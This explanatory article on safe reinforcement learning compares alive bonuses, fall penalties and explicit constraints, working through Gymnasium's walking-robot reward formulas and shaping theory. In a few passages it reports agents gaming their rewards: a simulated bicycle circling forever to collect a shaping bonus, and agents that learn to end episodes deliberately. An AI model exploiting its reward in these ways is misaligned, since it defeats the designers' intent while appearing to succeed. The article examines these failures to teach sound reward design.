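# Safety in reinforcement learning: bonuses for safe states versus explicit constraints

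## Three ways to tell a learning agent what is safe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The method suits problems where scoring a behaviour is easier than specifying it, such as making a robot walk. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that deals with agents that could do damage, either while they learn or once they are in use.

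A designer has to express "do no damage" in a form that a training algorithm can use. The designer can reward the agent for staying in safe states, penalise it for entering unsafe ones, or set a limit on unsafe behaviour that applies however much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it. The choice matters for AI safety because the optimiser determines how the agent handles anything the designer leaves out of the reward, so an agent that finds a dangerous way to earn more reward is still following its instructions.

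### One robot, step by step

*Humanoid*, a standard test task in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium software library, has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A simulated robot with a torso, two legs and two arms has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each step of 0.015 seconds, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. By default, the state is 348 numbers, which cover the positions and velocities of the body parts and the forces on them. The agent responds with an action, here 17 numbers that set the torques at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward for that step. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule that turns states into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives each action a probability instead of picking one.

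An episode is one attempt at the task and here lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by gamma to the power k, where gamma is slightly below 1. With gamma at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting keeps the sums finite in tasks that never end, but it also means that a distant accident has very little effect on what the agent does now.

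If the height of the torso's centre leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0 metres, the simulator counts the robot as unhealthy and ends the episode early, which researchers call termination. Termination adds no penalty of its own. The robot loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps, which may be large or zero depending on how the designer wrote the reward function.

### Bonus, penalty and limit

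In *Humanoid*, the agent gets a bonus of 5 points for every step in the healthy range, in addition to reward terms for forward speed and effort. A robot that stays up for a whole episode collects 5,000 points from the bonus alone, before discounting, while one that falls at step 200 collects about 1,000. Falling therefore lowers the agent's total reward substantially, even though no term in the reward refers to it.

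Instead of giving a bonus, the designer could penalise falls directly by subtracting, say, 100 points whenever the torso goes down. If staying upright were the whole task, the bonus and the penalty would favour the same behaviour, since with discounting both give the highest return to the robot that stays up longest. But the robot also earns points for speed, so the best policy accepts a fall whenever the extra speed adds more to the return than the fall subtracts.

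With an explicit constraint, the designer removes falls from the reward. The simulator returns a separate signal for them, called the cost, which is 1 on a step when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a limit on the cost.

As an invented example, suppose the robot can learn only two gaits. The careful gait earns 3,000 points per episode on average and ends in a fall in 1% of episodes. The fast gait earns 3,600 and ends in a fall in 10%. With a penalty of P points per fall, the fast gait scores higher whenever 3,600 − 0.10P is greater than 3,000 − 0.01P, which holds for any P below about 6,667. A designer who guesses 1,000 therefore gets the fast gait, while a guess of 7,000 produces the careful one. If stronger motors later raise the fast gait's earnings to 4,600, the penalty has to exceed about 17,800 to keep the robot using the careful gait. A limit of five falls per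 hundred episodes rules out a robot that always uses the fast gait, whatever that gait earns, and the designer can set the limit before knowing what gaits exist.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) made this difficulty central to their case for constraints in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that a designer has no way to convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty and check it before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They also noted that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which fewer incidents make the system no safer in any useful sense. A constraint can express that point as a threshold, whereas a penalty per fall keeps rewarding every further reduction.

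Designers still have to describe the harm correctly. A cost based only on torso height doesn't penalize a robot that stays upright and walks into somebody. Critics have said that constraints therefore only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost, and Ray and colleagues took this criticism seriously. They replied, partly as conjecture, that a cost for striking a human should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product, because it applies whatever the robot is building. They also expected methods for learning rewards from human data to work for costs.

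### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal version starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Adding costs and limits turns it into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. With one cost, the problem is:

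maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and J_r(π) is its expected return, averaged over random starting positions, the randomness of the world and the policy's own random choices. J_c(π) is the same average for the cost c. A person chooses the threshold d. The policies that meet the limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the one with the highest expected return. A designer worried about several harms can give each its own cost and threshold.

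For the walking robot the symbols have a plain reading. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, and nobody discounts the cost, then J_c(π) is the probability that the robot falls during an episode. Setting d to 0.05 allows falls in five episodes out of a hundred. The penalty approach, by comparison, maximises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) with no limit at all, where λ is a penalty weight that the designer fixes in advance. (Lagrangian methods, a common way to solve CMDPs, adjust λ during training.)

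The mathematics came from the control of systems such as queues. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can minimise one cost while keeping the others within bounds. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the learning methods into two families. One family changes the objective: it optimises the worst case, weighs return against risk, or adds a constraint. This family includes both penalties for falling and CMDPs. The other family keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using prior knowledge, demonstrations, a teacher or a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the families overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. The safety chapter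 of a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the two together, covering constrained training as well as components that check or replace individual actions.

García and Fernández were less enthusiastic about constraints than Ray and colleagues. They objected that the threshold is hard to choose, since a poor choice makes the limit too permissive or too restrictive. They added that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, before training has finished.

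### Safe after training and safe during it

The 2015 survey defines safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two separate questions: whether the finished policy is safe, and how much harm the agent did while learning it.

Suppose the walking robot trains for 10,000 episodes and falls in 2,000 of them, nearly all early on, and that the finished policy falls in 1% of episodes. The finished policy meets a limit of 5%, but the robot fell in 20% of episodes during training. Most training takes place in simulators, where those 2,000 falls would only use up computing time. On a physical robot, they would break hardware and could injure someone standing nearby.

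Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the finished policy and the training run separately. They record the return and the cost per episode for the finished policy, and the cost rate for the training run. The cost rate is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which can be compared with d. They acknowledged that the cost rate is a blunt measure. The average over a very long run can hide a disastrous start, and a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

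The limit in a CMDP defines which finished policies are acceptable, but not how to reach one safely. An algorithm usually estimates J_c from episodes that the robot has already run, so the first evidence that a gait is dangerous tends to be a fall. García and Fernández made the same point about random exploration, noting that the agent must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Their example was a helicopter learning to hover, where occasional random actions may lead to constant crashes.

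Newer algorithms still have this problem. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the common ways of solving constrained problems and concluded that they generally do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) likewise describes significant violations during training, particularly when an agent explores new states or actions. Mestres and colleagues propose a method that, if the first policy is safe, keeps later violations small with high probability, within a margin that depends on the errors in its estimates. They note that the implementation they ran on a humanoid robot and a drone does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

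### A limit on the average and a rule for every step

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, so individual episodes can still be bad. In the two-gait example with d at 0.05, a robot that always walks carefully satisfies the limit, but the optimal policy picks the fast gait at random in four episodes out of nine. This raises the average reward from 3,000 to about 3,267 and the fall rate to exactly 5%, the most the limit allows.

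Designers who want something stricter can choose from several constraint formulations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. The table shows four of them, without discounting, for a robot that gets up after a fall and continues. Each step on the ground has a cost of 1.

| What the designer limits | In symbols | What it means for the robot |
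|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ c_t] ≤ d | On average, at most d steps per episode on the ground |
| Chance of ever being unsafe | P(some c_t > 0) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of episodes contain a fall |
| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1 | No episode has more than d steps on the ground |
| Cost at every step, with certainty | P(c_t = 0) = 1 for every t | The robot never falls |

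The first two rows are easy to confuse. One robot might touch the ground for a single step in every episode, while another walks perfectly in 99 episodes and lies on the ground for 100 steps in the hundredth. Both average one unsafe step per episode, but the chance that an episode contains a fall is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer who wants falls in at most 1% of episodes can guarantee this by requiring an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. This requirement is stricter than necessary. It rules out the second robot, which falls in exactly 1% of episodes, because it stays down too long when it falls. The guarantee also depends on counting every unsafe step in full. If the designer discounts later steps, a fall late in the episode adds little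 to the total cost. Mestres and colleagues make the general point that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two are not equivalent.

A constraint that must hold at every step is much harder to satisfy than a limit on average cost, especially from the start of training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses problems in which constraints must hold with probability 1 even while the agent learns, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples. Training under a limit on average cost will not meet this standard by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, recommends adding protection at run time because policies trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions. That protection has to use knowledge the agent has not yet learned. As García and Fernández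 put it, an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

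## What the rewards in standard walking tasks count as safe

In the standard walking tasks, the designer supplies that outside knowledge as a few numbers: a range of heights for the torso, sometimes a range of angles, and a bonus for each step spent within them. The tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator and first appeared in 2016 in Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, but acknowledges that the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic. The rewards are still worth reading closely because a good score reflects safety only to the extent that these numbers capture it.

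### Four formulas and an exception

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and *Walker2D* adds a second leg. *Ant* has four legs and moves in three dimensions, as *Humanoid* does. At each step, Hopper and Walker2D earn:

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost

Ant and Humanoid have one more term:

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

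The healthy reward is the alive bonus. The forward reward is a weight multiplied by the robot's speed in one fixed direction, so moving backward earns a negative amount. The control cost is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared actions. The contact cost is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared external forces on the body parts, with a cap that differs between the two robots.

The last column of the table follows from the control weights and the largest actions that each robot can take.

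| Task | Bonus per healthy step | Forward reward at 1 m/s | Healthy torso height | Healthy torso angle | Largest control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | above 0.7 m | within 0.2 radians (11°) of upright | 0.003 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.8 to 2.0 m | within 1 radian (57°) of upright | 0.006 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 m | no test | 4 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 1.0 to 2.0 m | no test | 0.272 |
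| Half Cheetah | none | 1 | no test | no test | 0.6 |

Hopper, Walker2D and Ant follow the same termination rule as Humanoid by default, and their episodes also last at most 1,000 steps. In simulated time, 1,000 steps is 8 seconds for Hopper and Walker2D and 50 seconds for Ant.

Hopper also requires its torso angle, joint angles and all velocities to stay between −100 and 100. A joint turning at 99 radians per second (almost 16 revolutions per second) passes this test, and so does a torso moving at 99 metres per second. The limit can catch a numerical failure in the simulation, but it is far too loose to protect a machine. Ant and Walker2D have an even weaker test, which requires only that the numbers be finite.

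The exception is the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a two-legged running robot confined to a vertical plane. Its reward is the forward reward minus the control cost. The task has no bonus or healthy test, and its episodes never end early. If the robot flips over and slides along on its back, it gets the same reward as it would for running at that speed.

### What a healthy step is worth to the Humanoid

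A Humanoid can collect the full 5,000 points in bonuses by standing still, with small penalties for effort and contact. Forward motion adds 1.25 points per step for each metre per second, so one step's bonus equals the forward reward at 4 m/s, a brisk running pace for a person. A robot that kept up that speed for the whole episode would earn about 10,000 points, roughly twice as much as one that has learned only to stand.

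Very different behaviours can produce the same total reward. A robot that walks at 0.8 m/s and never falls can score 6,000, and so can one that runs at 4 m/s and falls after 600 steps. Gymnasium reports each reward term separately as well as the total, so a researcher can tell these robots apart, but a table of average returns doesn't show the difference.

The formula also implies a price for falling. Suppose a robot can either walk at speed v₁ for all 1,000 steps or run at a higher speed v₂ and fall after N steps. Call the bonus b and the forward weight w. Leaving out effort, contact and discounting, running scores higher when:

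N > 1,000 × (b + w·v₁) / (b + w·v₂)

With the Humanoid's bonus and weight, a robot that runs at 4 m/s and then falls collects more reward than one that walks at 2 m/s and never falls, as long as it stays up for more than 750 steps. If it falls after 800 steps in every episode, it collects 8,000 points per episode, while the walking robot collects 7,500. The threshold would be 500 steps without a bonus and 600 with Walker2D's bonus and weight. A larger bonus increases the reward lost by falling, but with any finite bonus, some gain in speed will still make up for a sufficiently late fall.

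Much of the incentive to stay upright comes from the forward reward, which the robot also loses when the episode ends. A Hopper moving at 3 m/s loses about 4 points for each step it misses, and only 1 of those points comes from the bonus. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper, the score at which users conventionally call the task solved. A Hopper that reaches this score without falling averages about 2.8 m/s and gets roughly a quarter of its points from the bonus.

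### What the formulas leave out

None of the five rewards has an upper limit on speed. Going from 5 to 6 m/s adds as much reward as going from 1 to 2 m/s, whether or not the robot could stop or turn at the higher speed. Only forward motion counts, so Ant and Humanoid can drift sideways without losing reward.

The penalty for torque varies widely between tasks. A Humanoid that drives all 17 joints at full power loses 0.272 points per step, which it can recover by moving 0.22 m/s faster. In Walker2D, the penalty is close to zero. The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces an older version of the Walker2D model file, with a gear factor of 100, so an action of 1 produces a torque of 100 newton-metres. Applying that torque at one joint reduces the reward by 0.001 points.

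In Ant, the penalty for torque can exceed the bonus for staying healthy. An untrained Ant that picks its actions uniformly at random loses an average of 1.33 points per step to the control penalty and receives 1 point for being healthy. Unless it happens to move forward, it loses points by surviving, so ending the episode early would improve its return. The agent can also avoid the loss by using less torque, as a successful policy does. But early in training, an alive bonus gives the agent a reason to stay alive only if the other reward terms don't outweigh it.

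The simulator enforces joint limits mechanically. In the older Hopper file, the hip and knee can each rotate through 150 degrees. The reward has no term for driving a joint into its stop, though doing so can wear out or break a gearbox on a real robot.

Hopper, Walker2D and Half Cheetah have no penalty for impacts. Ant has one, but the simulator clips every component of the contact force to the range from −1 to 1 before squaring it. A force of 1,000 newtons therefore receives the same penalty as a force of 1 newton. With 78 force and torque components and a weight of 0.0005, the total penalty cannot exceed 0.039 points per step, about 4% of the bonus.

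For Humanoid, the weight is 0.0000005 and the cap is 10. A force of 1,000 newtons on one body part, roughly the weight of a 100 kg load, subtracts half a point, a tenth of the bonus. The penalty reaches its cap when the combined force is about 4,500 newtons, and greater forces don't increase it. The Farama Foundation's documentation is inconsistent about the cap. The printed formula applies it to the squared force before weighting, which would limit the penalty to 0.000005 points per step, while the list of settings applies it to the penalty itself. The second reading is more plausible, since under the first the penalty would be too small to matter.

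The episode usually ends before the Humanoid's body hits the floor, so even a correctly computed contact cost would leave out most of the damage from a fall.

Standard walking tasks don't reduce the bonus when a robot nearly falls. The Humanoid earns 5 points per step with its torso at the starting height of 1.4 metres, and the same 5 points at 1.01 metres while toppling. The test checks only height, so the torso can also lean at any angle. An Ant on its back counts as healthy as long as the centre of its torso is at least 0.2 metres up. Walker2D can lean by 50 degrees and keep its bonus, while the closely related Hopper loses it at 12. These ranges work as a rule for deciding when an attempt at walking has failed, but they give little information about how close the robot came to failing on earlier steps.

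The rewards also don't account for harm to anything but the robot. The Hopper's simulated world contains only the robot, a floor and a light, so the robot cannot walk into anyone. Humanoid's contact cost depends on the size of the force, not on what the robot hit.

### Errors in earlier versions

The Farama Foundation announced version 5 of the tasks on 4 October 2024. According to the version histories of Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, earlier versions gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy, and version 5 corrected this.

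The code suggests that wrongly giving robots the bonus in unhealthy states had only a small effect. In the older Hopper file that *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reproduces, the robot receives the bonus in any state as long as the termination rule is switched on. That rule ends the episode at the first unhealthy step, so the robot receives at most one bonus too many. The faulty condition has no effect with termination switched off, where a fallen robot could otherwise have collected the bonus for hundreds of steps. The older Walker2D file adds 1 point on every step and always ends the episode after a fall, so the error again affects only one step.

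The extra bonus is 5 points out of 4,500 for a Humanoid that falls after 900 steps, and 5 out of 100 for an untrained one that falls after 20. The Foundation reports that the correction speeds up learning, which is plausible early in training, when episodes are short and the last step makes up a noticeable share of the return. The final step matters more when a designer adds a separate reward for failure, as Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues did in *SafeExplorer* (2026).

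The contact cost had more serious problems. In a GitHub issue titled *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that the forces in Ant and Humanoid were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so the same task's reward depended on the simulator version. In version 4, Humanoid's contact cost was always zero, and Ant left the term out unless the user switched it on. Version 5 restored it in both tasks, and Humanoid's default weight and cap were the same as in version 3.

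An agent trained on version 4 of Humanoid could therefore stamp on the floor with any force without losing reward, even though the task's inherited reward included a penalty for large contact forces. Researchers who compare scores across versions are thus also comparing agents trained on different rewards. Walker2D had a fault in its robot model too: from version 2 to version 4, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the right foot slid more easily. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9.

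### Choosing the ranges for another robot

Version 5 lets users load models of commercial robots, but they must then define "healthy" for each one. In its examples, the Farama Foundation uses a height range of 0.48 to 0.68 metres for ANYmal B, a four-legged robot from ANYbotics, and 0.195 to 0.75 metres for Unitree's smaller Go1. Go1's range is therefore more than 55 centimetres wide, compared with 20 for ANYmal B. The Foundation says it based these ranges on each robot's height, and it advises users to adjust the range to fit their own robot.

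For OP3, a small humanoid made by Robotis, the example sets the control and contact costs to zero for prototyping, so the agent learns only from the bonus and the forward reward. The example leaves the bonus at 5 and the forward weight at 1.25, values that suit the larger default robot. If OP3 walks at 0.4 m/s, it earns 0.5 points per step for moving and 5 for staying up. Standing still would earn 5 of those 5.5 points. A bonus that suits a robot that can run can leave a slower one with little to gain from walking, so a designer who changes the robot has to reconsider the bonus along with the height range.

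### Multiplying instead of adding

All four tasks that have a bonus add it to the reward for speed, so a robot can make up for less of one with more of the other. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark for a humanoid with dexterous hands, instead multiplies the task reward for walking by a stability term.

Multiplication changes the incentives. Suppose the reward is the robot's speed times a stability score from 0 to 1. A robot that is only half stable earns half as much for the same speed, and one with a stability of 0 earns nothing however fast it moves. Standing perfectly still also earns nothing if the reward is purely this product, whereas it earns 5,000 points in Humanoid. And because a graded score starts to drop before the robot falls, a near-fall reduces the reward.

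The agent can still trade stability for speed, though at a different rate. A 10% loss of stability increases the reward whenever it brings more than an 11% gain in speed. The designer can limit this by capping the speed term at a target, so that going faster adds no reward. The product also makes learning harder, because a robot on the floor gets almost no reward whatever it does, so the agent gets little information about which movements would help it get up.

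Safety constraints can describe the robot's posture in more detail. For a walking Unitree G1 humanoid, Mestres and colleagues require a base height of at least 0.67 metres, a sideways tilt of at most 0.35 radians (20°) and a forward or backward tilt of at most 0.5 radians (29°). They also require the centre of pressure, the point at which the ground's force on the feet effectively acts, to stay within the area that the feet support. A robot that is tipping over can violate the limits on tilt and centre of pressure before its torso has dropped far enough to fail a Humanoid-style height test.

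## What can be proved about bonuses and penalties

An alive bonus is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a task's reward to steer what the agent learns. The best-known theorem about shaping describes additions that never change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a designer who gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each step from a state s to a next state s′, the designer adds this term to the reward:

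F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the best policies stay the same whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof works because the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, the γ^T Φ(s_T) term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the agent's return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

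In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows how other additions to the reward can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point and the agent does better by circling for ever than by reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position closer to the goal, a move back also loses the 3 points added for the move forward, so each round trip loses 2 points. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle circled in this way. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of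 20 to 50 metres.

Potential-based shaping therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it cannot make an unsafe optimal policy safe. A designer can assign high potentials to stable postures and low ones to precarious postures, and the agent may learn faster. But if the best policy for the original reward makes the agent fall over, it is still the best policy after shaping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are.

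Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of addition to the reward guarantees that the best policies stay the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics use simpler shaping terms that lack this guarantee. A safety term must lack it, because the designer wants to change which policy is best.

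### From bonus to penalty

Suppose a task never ends and gives a bonus of b at every step. The bonus then adds b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every policy. Because this amount is the same for all policies, it doesn't affect which one is best.

Termination changes this. If the robot falls on its Nth step and the episode ends there, it collects only the first N terms:

b(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^(N−1) × γb/(1 − γ)

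The first term on the right is the same constant as before. The second is a penalty of γb/(1 − γ), applied on the step when the robot falls and multiplied by γ^(N−1), the usual discount for the Nth step. An alive bonus with termination therefore ranks policies exactly as this penalty would, provided that a fall ends the episode in both cases, so results about penalties also apply to bonuses.

The alive bonus differs from potential-based shaping by the same amount. If every healthy state has a potential of −b/(1 − γ) and the fallen state has a potential of zero, the formula for F gives b on each step between healthy states, as an alive bonus does. But on the step when the robot falls, it gives b/(1 − γ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot gets 100 points for falling, which exactly offsets the bonuses it will miss. The alive bonus gives only 1 point on that step, so compared with shaping, it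 penalizes the fall by 99 points.

The penalty therefore depends on gamma as much as on the bonus. At a gamma of 0.99, Hopper's bonus of 1 amounts to a penalty of 99 points per fall, and Humanoid's bonus of 5 to a penalty of 495. At 0.999, the penalties are 999 and 4,995. (Version 5 of these tasks withholds the bonus on the falling step, which raises the penalty to b/(1 − γ), or 100 points for Hopper at 0.99.) A researcher who changes gamma to make training more stable also changes the penalty for falling, perhaps without noticing.

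The identity assumes that the task would continue for ever if the agent never fell. If the agent maximises an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, the bonus is equivalent to penalising a fall by b for each remaining step, so a fall on the last step carries no penalty.

### How large the bonus has to be

As an invented example, take a robot with two gaits and gamma at 0.99. The cautious gait earns 1 point per step and never falls. The fast gait earns 4 points per step and falls with probability q on each step, which ends the episode. The value V of a gait is the reward and bonus for the current step, plus the discounted value of carrying on if the robot is still up:

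V = reward + b + γ(1 − q)V

Solving for V gives:

V = (reward + b) / (1 − γ(1 − q))

The cautious gait is worth 100(1 + b). If the fast gait has a 1% chance of falling on each step, it is worth about 50.3(4 + b), and caution wins only if b exceeds about 2.03. In general, the condition for caution is:

b > 3(1 − γ)/(γq) − 1

The 3 is the difference in reward between the gaits. The 1 at the end is the cautious gait's reward, which acts like a bonus because the robot also loses it by falling.

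| Chance of a fall per step (q) | 1,000-step episodes in which the fast gait falls | Smallest bonus that makes caution best | Equivalent penalty per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 2.03 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 29.3 | 2,901 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 302 | 29,901 |

Reducing risk tenfold requires a bonus roughly ten times as large. The bonus discourages risk but sets no upper limit on it. With a bonus of 5, the agent avoids the most dangerous version of the fast gait but adopts the version in the second row, which falls in 63% of episodes.

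The threshold also rises if the fast gait earns more, as the penalty's threshold did in the earlier example. A longer horizon lowers the threshold because the agent gives more weight to what it would lose by falling hundreds of steps later. For example, raising gamma to 0.999 lowers the threshold for q = 0.001 from 29.3 to 2.0.

In a task with a fixed number of gaits, some finite bonus makes the cautious gait the best choice. A finite bonus may not be enough for a robot that can choose any speed. If going s faster earns s extra points per step and brings a fall probability of 0.001s² per step, the extra reward outweighs the risk whenever s is below about 10.1/(1 + b). A larger bonus b reduces the risk the best policy takes, but no finite bonus eliminates it.

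### When ending the episode pays

The identity also holds when b is negative, and the penalty for falling then becomes a reward. If a robot loses 1 point on every step whatever it does, falling saves it 99 points at a gamma of 0.99. The untrained Ant from the walking tasks loses a net 0.33 points or so per step, so it would gain about 33 points by ending the episode immediately rather than continuing the same way forever.

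Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, which covers their work on Atalante, a walking exoskeleton for people with disabilities. They enforced limits on posture and joint speed by terminating episodes. They wrote that if the reward is always positive, termination makes the agent averse to risk, because failure cuts off future reward, and that otherwise the agent tends to end its episodes on purpose.

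The reward does not have to be positive on every step to give the agent a reason to stay up. It is enough that some policy would earn a positive return from the current state, even if the reward is negative on a few steps. But early in training, the agent may not have found such a policy, and its long episodes may have earned lower returns than its short ones. Keeping the reward positive on every step during this period protects the agent from learning to end episodes early.

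The designer can also leave the reward negative and add a failure penalty. For a robot that loses c points on every step, the penalty has to exceed γc/(1 − γ), or 99c at a gamma of 0.99. A designer can easily make the reward negative by accident. A reward that adds a bonus of 1 and typically subtracts 0.8 for effort favours staying up, but if the designer later raises the effort term to 1.2 to get smoother movements, the same termination rule favours falling.

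### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when a penalty makes the best policy avoid failure altogether. The analysis has to account for states that are not failures themselves but lead to one whatever the agent does. An example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. Massiani and colleagues use the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The speeding car is outside the kernel, as is a robot that is toppling beyond recovery.

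Their theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that failure is absorbing, so the agent cannot recover and collect more reward, and that an agent that leaves the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty p* such that, with any larger penalty, every optimal policy keeps the agent in the kernel if it starts there. Each of these policies also collects as much reward as any safe policy can.

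The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. An agent outside the kernel can collect some reward before it fails, but within T steps it incurs a discounted penalty of at least pγ^T. Raising p therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent can always choose a policy that never incurs the penalty, so the value there has a lower bound that doesn't depend on p. Once p is large enough that every state outside has a lower value than every state inside, no optimal policy leaves the kernel. The agent then never incurs the penalty, so increasing p further changes neither the optimal policy nor its return.

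In discrete time the sufficient penalty is:

p* = [R_out(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

Here R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for any action that does lead into it. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. Adding an alive bonus b to every step up to and including the failure lowers p* by exactly γb/(1 − γ), which agrees with the identity.

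Because of the division by γ^T, slower failures require larger penalties to deter. In one example from *Safe Value Functions*, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it drives along and gains reward while it falls off the edge. With the settings used there, a fall that lasts 1 unit of time requires a penalty of about 4.4, and one that lasts 3 units requires about 39. If one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one.

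Thomas and colleagues proved a simpler bound for deterministic tasks. The agent loses C points on every step after a failure, for ever, and failure comes at most H steps after the agent enters a state it cannot recover from. If the ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, safe actions are always better than unsafe ones when:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A penalty of C on every step after failure has the same effect as an alive bonus of C on every step before it, because the two reward schemes differ by a constant C throughout. The bound therefore also gives a sufficient alive bonus. With rewards between 1 and 4, as in the two-gait example, and gamma at 0.99, a bonus of 0.06 is enough if the robot hits the ground within 30 steps of losing its balance. If the fall could take 300 steps, the bonus would have to be about 57.

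The two-gait example needed a bonus of 29.3 at q = 0.001 with the same rewards and gamma. In a deterministic task, a policy that leaves the kernel is certain to incur the penalty soon. The fast gait has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of incurring it on each step, so the penalty must be correspondingly larger to have the same influence. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to random disturbances if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure under any disturbance. If there are none, as with a robot that always has some chance of falling, they consider their definition of safety unsuitable and expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task.

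*MOPA* similarly relates termination to constraints by defining a version of a task that ends early and has the same optimal value function as the constrained task. Termination without a bonus or penalty cannot achieve this in general. In the two-gait example with b at 0 and q at 0.01, the fast gait is worth 201 points and the cautious one 100, so the agent chooses the fast gait despite the falls. Matching a rule against falling therefore has to depend on what the agent receives when the episode ends.

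### What the rest of the reward does to the penalty

The size of the necessary penalty depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that can crash or drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 point for sitting at the target orbit and nothing anywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 point for being near the target position at any speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because satellites moving too fast to avoid failure also earned the point. When the reward instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136, because some safe states scored so low that failing would have been better under a smaller penalty.

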